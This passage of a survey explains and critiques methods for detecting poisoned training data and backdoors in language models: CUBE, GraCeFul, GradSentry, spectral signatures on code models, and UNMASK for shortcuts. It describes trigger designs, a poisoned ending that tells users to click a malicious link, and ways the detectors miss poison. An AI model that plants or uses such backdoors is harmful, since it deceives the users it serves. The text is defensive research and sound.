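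For text classifiers, the rest of activation clustering needs only small changes. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar method called CUBE. The defender fine-tunes a language model on the suspect data, records the last hidden state for each text and reduces it to 10 numbers with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring points together. HDBSCAN then groups the points by density, without needing the number of clusters in advance. For each label, the defender keeps the largest cluster and deletes everything else. Unlike k-means with k = 2, HDBSCAN can leave a clean class whole, but if a clean class has two natural groups, the defender loses the smaller one.

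The test of CUBE used BERT, a language model from 2018, and 6,920 sentences from film reviews, 10% of them poisoned. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The last column is for a model trained after removing exactly the poisoned sentences.

| Trigger | No defence | Best of four other defences | CUBE | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
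| A fixed sentence | 100% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| A sentence structure | 86.1% | 88.5% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| A writing style | 77.3% | 81.6% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Even a model with no backdoor gets many of these sentences wrong, probably because rewriting a sentence in another structure or style can change its meaning. CUBE's main advantage is in the last two rows, where the triggers don't contain the suspicious words that the other defences are designed to detect, according to Cui and colleagues.

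### Grouping examples without classes

A generative model has no labels to sort examples by. Llama-2-7B, the model in most of the experiments below, picks each token of its answer from a vocabulary of 32,000. Different questions seldom have the same answer, so if we grouped the examples by exact answer, most groups would have only one member.

The usual replacement is to treat the whole training set as a single class. Differences in topic or format, which sorting by label would partly remove, can then hide the difference between clean and poisoned examples. The poisoned examples also make up a smaller share of the data the defender examines, because they are no longer concentrated in one target class.

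Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran CUBE in this setting in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. They poisoned 10% of the examples in each of four question-answering datasets, adding a trigger to the question and ending the correct answer with a fixed instruction to click a malicious link. CUBE found every poisoned example but also deleted many clean ones. On FreebaseQA, a set of 5,000 trivia questions, with rare words as the trigger, its scores imply that it deleted about 1,560 of the 4,500 clean examples along with the 500 poisoned ones.

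The plots of the hidden states suggest why. The clean examples formed two clusters some way apart, and so did the poisoned ones. A pretrained model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it may distinguish kinds of question before fine-tuning begins. If so, a rule that keeps only the largest cluster will delete clean questions of the less common kind.

### Clustering gradients with GraCeFul

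Wu and colleagues propose clustering gradients instead. Their method, GraCeFul, uses the gradient for the output matrix W, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one example, this gradient is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens the model has to predict. Here hₜ is the hidden state just before token t, pₜ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the whole vocabulary, and eₜ is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. As in logistic regression, the gradient is the error multiplied by the features. It also has the same size for every text, because the sum merges all the tokens into one matrix.

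Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Paris", "click" and "the". In a clean example the correct token is "Paris", and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The error is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which has a length of about 0.24. In a poisoned example the answer continues with "click", and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. This error is (0.4, −0.9, 0.5), which has a length of about 1.1. If the hidden states are equally long, the unexpected "click" contributes about 4.5 times as much to the gradient as the expected "Paris".

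GraCeFul then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each training example, before any fine-tuning.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of wave patterns, from slow to fast.
3. Keep the slowest eighth of the waves in each dimension, or 1/64 of the total, and reduce these to 32 numbers with PCA.
4. Split the whole training set into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, which merges similar examples step by step.
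5. Delete the smaller cluster.

The reason for the second step is an earlier finding that, at low frequencies, models learn backdoors faster than ordinary answers. But with the standard scaling, the transform only rotates the data and leaves all distances and angles the same, so any benefit must come from discarding the high frequencies. Wu and colleagues tested other layers and clustering methods but did not test the same procedure without the transform, so it is unclear how much the transform contributes.

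Clustering the gradients themselves worked very well. On Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul found at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples in three of the datasets and 87% to 89% in the fourth, WebQA, with almost no false alarms. The attacks' success rate fell to 0% in all twelve tests. K-means and spectral clustering did about as well as hierarchical clustering, so what was clustered again mattered more than the clustering algorithm. The choice of layer also mattered, since the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time when the gradients came from the first attention layer instead of the output matrix.

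On one dataset, GraCeFul took 40 minutes before training and CUBE took 114, partly because CUBE first has to train the model for one pass. Fine-tuning without a defence took 252 minutes.

However, GraCeFul always deletes one of its two clusters without testing whether that cluster is poisoned. On a clean dataset, it can only remove clean examples. If more than half the data is poisoned, it deletes the clean examples even when it separates them perfectly from the poisoned ones.

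### Scoring one gradient at a time with GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by giving each example a score based only on its own gradient. They use the same output matrix and keep an eighth of its rows and columns. They then compute the 16 largest singular values of the gradient, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and divide each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is the normalised spectral entropy of these shares:

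H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

H is 0 if one singular value accounts for the whole total, 0.5 if four are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if all sixteen are equal. Spectral signatures also use singular values, but their matrix has one row for each example in a class. Here the matrix comes from a single example, so the score doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset.

The defender still needs a threshold, which depends on the dataset. GradSentry smooths the distribution of scores, finds the peaks nearest to 0 and 1, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

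Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-2-7B with the same four datasets and four kinds of trigger. In this table, F1 is the average over the four triggers with 10% of the data poisoned. "Kept" is the share of examples each method kept when the dataset was clean.

| Dataset | CUBE: F1 | Kept | GraCeFul: F1 | Kept | GradSentry: F1 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 51.7% | 79.5% | 94.2% | 52.5% | 71.4% | 89.4% |
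| FreebaseQA | 38.9% | 66.2% | 100% | 95.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 37.0% | 56.8% | 99.8% | 77.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 53.9% | 91.2% | 99.5% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

GraCeFul had the best F1 on all four datasets, but it deleted almost half of the clean version of WebQA. On the poisoned version, it missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples. GradSentry found all 340 but also deleted roughly 250 to 300 clean examples. Despite these errors, both methods disabled the backdoor, whose success rate was 0% with GradSentry in all 16 tests and at most 0.3% with GraCeFul.

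GradSentry also found every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. When more than half the data was poisoned, its F1 averaged 98.8%, while the other two methods fell to 50% or less. Few attackers would poison that much of the data, though, and GradSentry's F1 averaged only 82.4% at rates of 5% or below.

Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples have high entropy because the model has to both answer the question and learn the link between the trigger and the attacker's text, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The number of predicted tokens may be a simpler explanation. Each predicted token adds a matrix with one nonzero singular value to the gradient, so the gradient can't have more nonzero singular values than there are predicted tokens. The clean answers in these datasets average about 5 tokens. If the loss counts only the answer, as is common in this kind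 of fine-tuning, the entropy for a five-token answer can't exceed log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. The attacker's ending adds roughly ten tokens, which raises the limit to about 0.98.

GradSentry may therefore be detecting long answers to some extent. This could also explain the false alarms on WebQA, where an answer can be a list. Every attack in both studies appended the same ending, including one that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade GradSentry by adding ordinary sentences to the question. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another would be a much harder test, as would a dataset whose clean answers are a few paragraphs long.

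The score separated clean from poisoned examples in six other models, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer. But the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80, so the fallback value of 0.7 would suit some models better than others.

### Spectral signatures on code models

Neither gradient study tested the original activation clustering or spectral signatures. Researchers who work on code models have used spectral signatures more often, usually with settings copied from earlier work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examines how much those settings matter.

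The task was to summarise Python functions in a sentence. The poisoned examples replaced the correct summary with "This function is load from the disk safely." The trigger was either a fixed piece of code that never affects the result, a random piece of such code generated from a grammar, or a change adapted to each function. The three triggers and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10% of the data) gave nine attacks, all of which succeeded every time without a defence.

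Summaries aren't classes, so the defender again scores the whole dataset together. The study varied three settings:

- the number of directions, k, from 1 to 50, since the original method uses only the direction of greatest spread
- the model that supplies the activations, CodeBERT or CodeT5
- the share of examples to delete, 10% or 15%

With 28 combinations for each attack, the experiments took 1,260 hours on powerful graphics processors. The usual setting is k = 10, deleting 1.5 times as many examples as are poisoned. In each cell below, the first number is the attack's success rate after using the usual setting, and the second is the rate after using the best one:

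| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0%, 0% | 98.3%, 28.1% | 100%, 42.1% |
| Random code | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4.3% | 100%, 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39.0%, 13.7% |

The best setting reduced the success rate in five of the nine attacks, by 50 percentage points on average. The study's average is 41.67 points because it includes a sixth attack, where both rates were 0%. These are the best results of 28 attempts, chosen after measuring them all, so a defender who has to choose in advance would probably do worse.

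The clearest pattern is that with 1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when k was at least 10, and 97.8% of the time when it was 3 or less. This fits the theory behind spectral signatures, since the direction of rare poison may not be among the first few. The evidence is weak for the study's recommendation of a small k at higher poisoning rates. With 5% poisoned, attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time on average for small k and 82.2% for large k, with margins of error of more than 10 points each.

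A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so the study suggests estimating it from the model's test score. If the test data come from the same poisoned source, a heavily poisoned model scores unusually high because it has memorized the attacker's summary. The score, out of 100, was 17.7 for a clean model, between 17.4 and 19.5 with 1% poisoning, and about 26 with 10%. If the score is far above published results, the defender should use a small k, and otherwise a large one. This won't work if the defender's test set is clean.

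The study also looked for a way to compare settings without retraining the model for each one. Researchers often use recall, but its rank correlation with the defence's success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of remaining examples that are clean. For a given poisoning rate and number of deletions, the two measures always rank the settings in the same order, so the clean share can do better only when the rate or the number of deletions varies. Part of its advantage is probably due to the poisoning rate, since datasets with less poison have both a higher clean share after deletion and weaker backdoors. Within the attacks at 5% or 10% poisoning, its correlation was about 0.57. Computing the clean share requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so it can help researchers who planted the backdoor, but not a defender with an unknown dataset.

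A small test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, used a poisoning rate of 1%. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the success rate for random code, from 100% to 50%, and for the adaptive trigger, from 25% to 12.5%. Fixed code still succeeded every time. The share of clean examples in the remaining data hardly changed in any of these cases, which is another reason to be cautious about using that share to choose settings.

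Input length also seems to affect detection. For the adaptive trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, the functions the method missed with CodeBERT averaged 118 tokens, compared with 91 for those it found. With CodeT5 the pattern was reversed: missed functions averaged 41 tokens and the others 120. The activations apparently reflect a function's length as well as the trigger, and do so differently in each model.

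### Shortcuts in text

Recent work on clustering in language models seems to focus mostly on backdoors, and there is little from 2025 or 2026 that clusters heatmaps or activations to find accidental shortcuts. One obstacle is that a word like "never" can be the third token in one sentence and the twentieth in another, so comparing heatmaps position by position, as SpRAy does with pixels, would usually put the two sentences in different clusters. Pooling the relevance in each channel of a hidden layer could avoid this, as it did for rulers in skin photographs.

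*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) looks for shortcuts in another way. It uses heatmap methods to choose which parts of a text to change, and describes recurring shortcuts such as relying too much on names and topical keywords.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) start from named patterns instead of clusters. They criticise an earlier method, which clustered hidden features, for producing groups that were only "opaque numeric indices". A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changes.

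This method was applied to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared, but this alone doesn't show that a model uses the word. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical test, BERT relied on nine, while a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six. For classifiers of film reviews, the method found patterns in the data but none that the models used.

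This method addresses two weaknesses of clustering, since every group has a readable definition and the edits test for cause. But unlike clustering, it can only find shortcuts that a language model proposes and can write as a short test.
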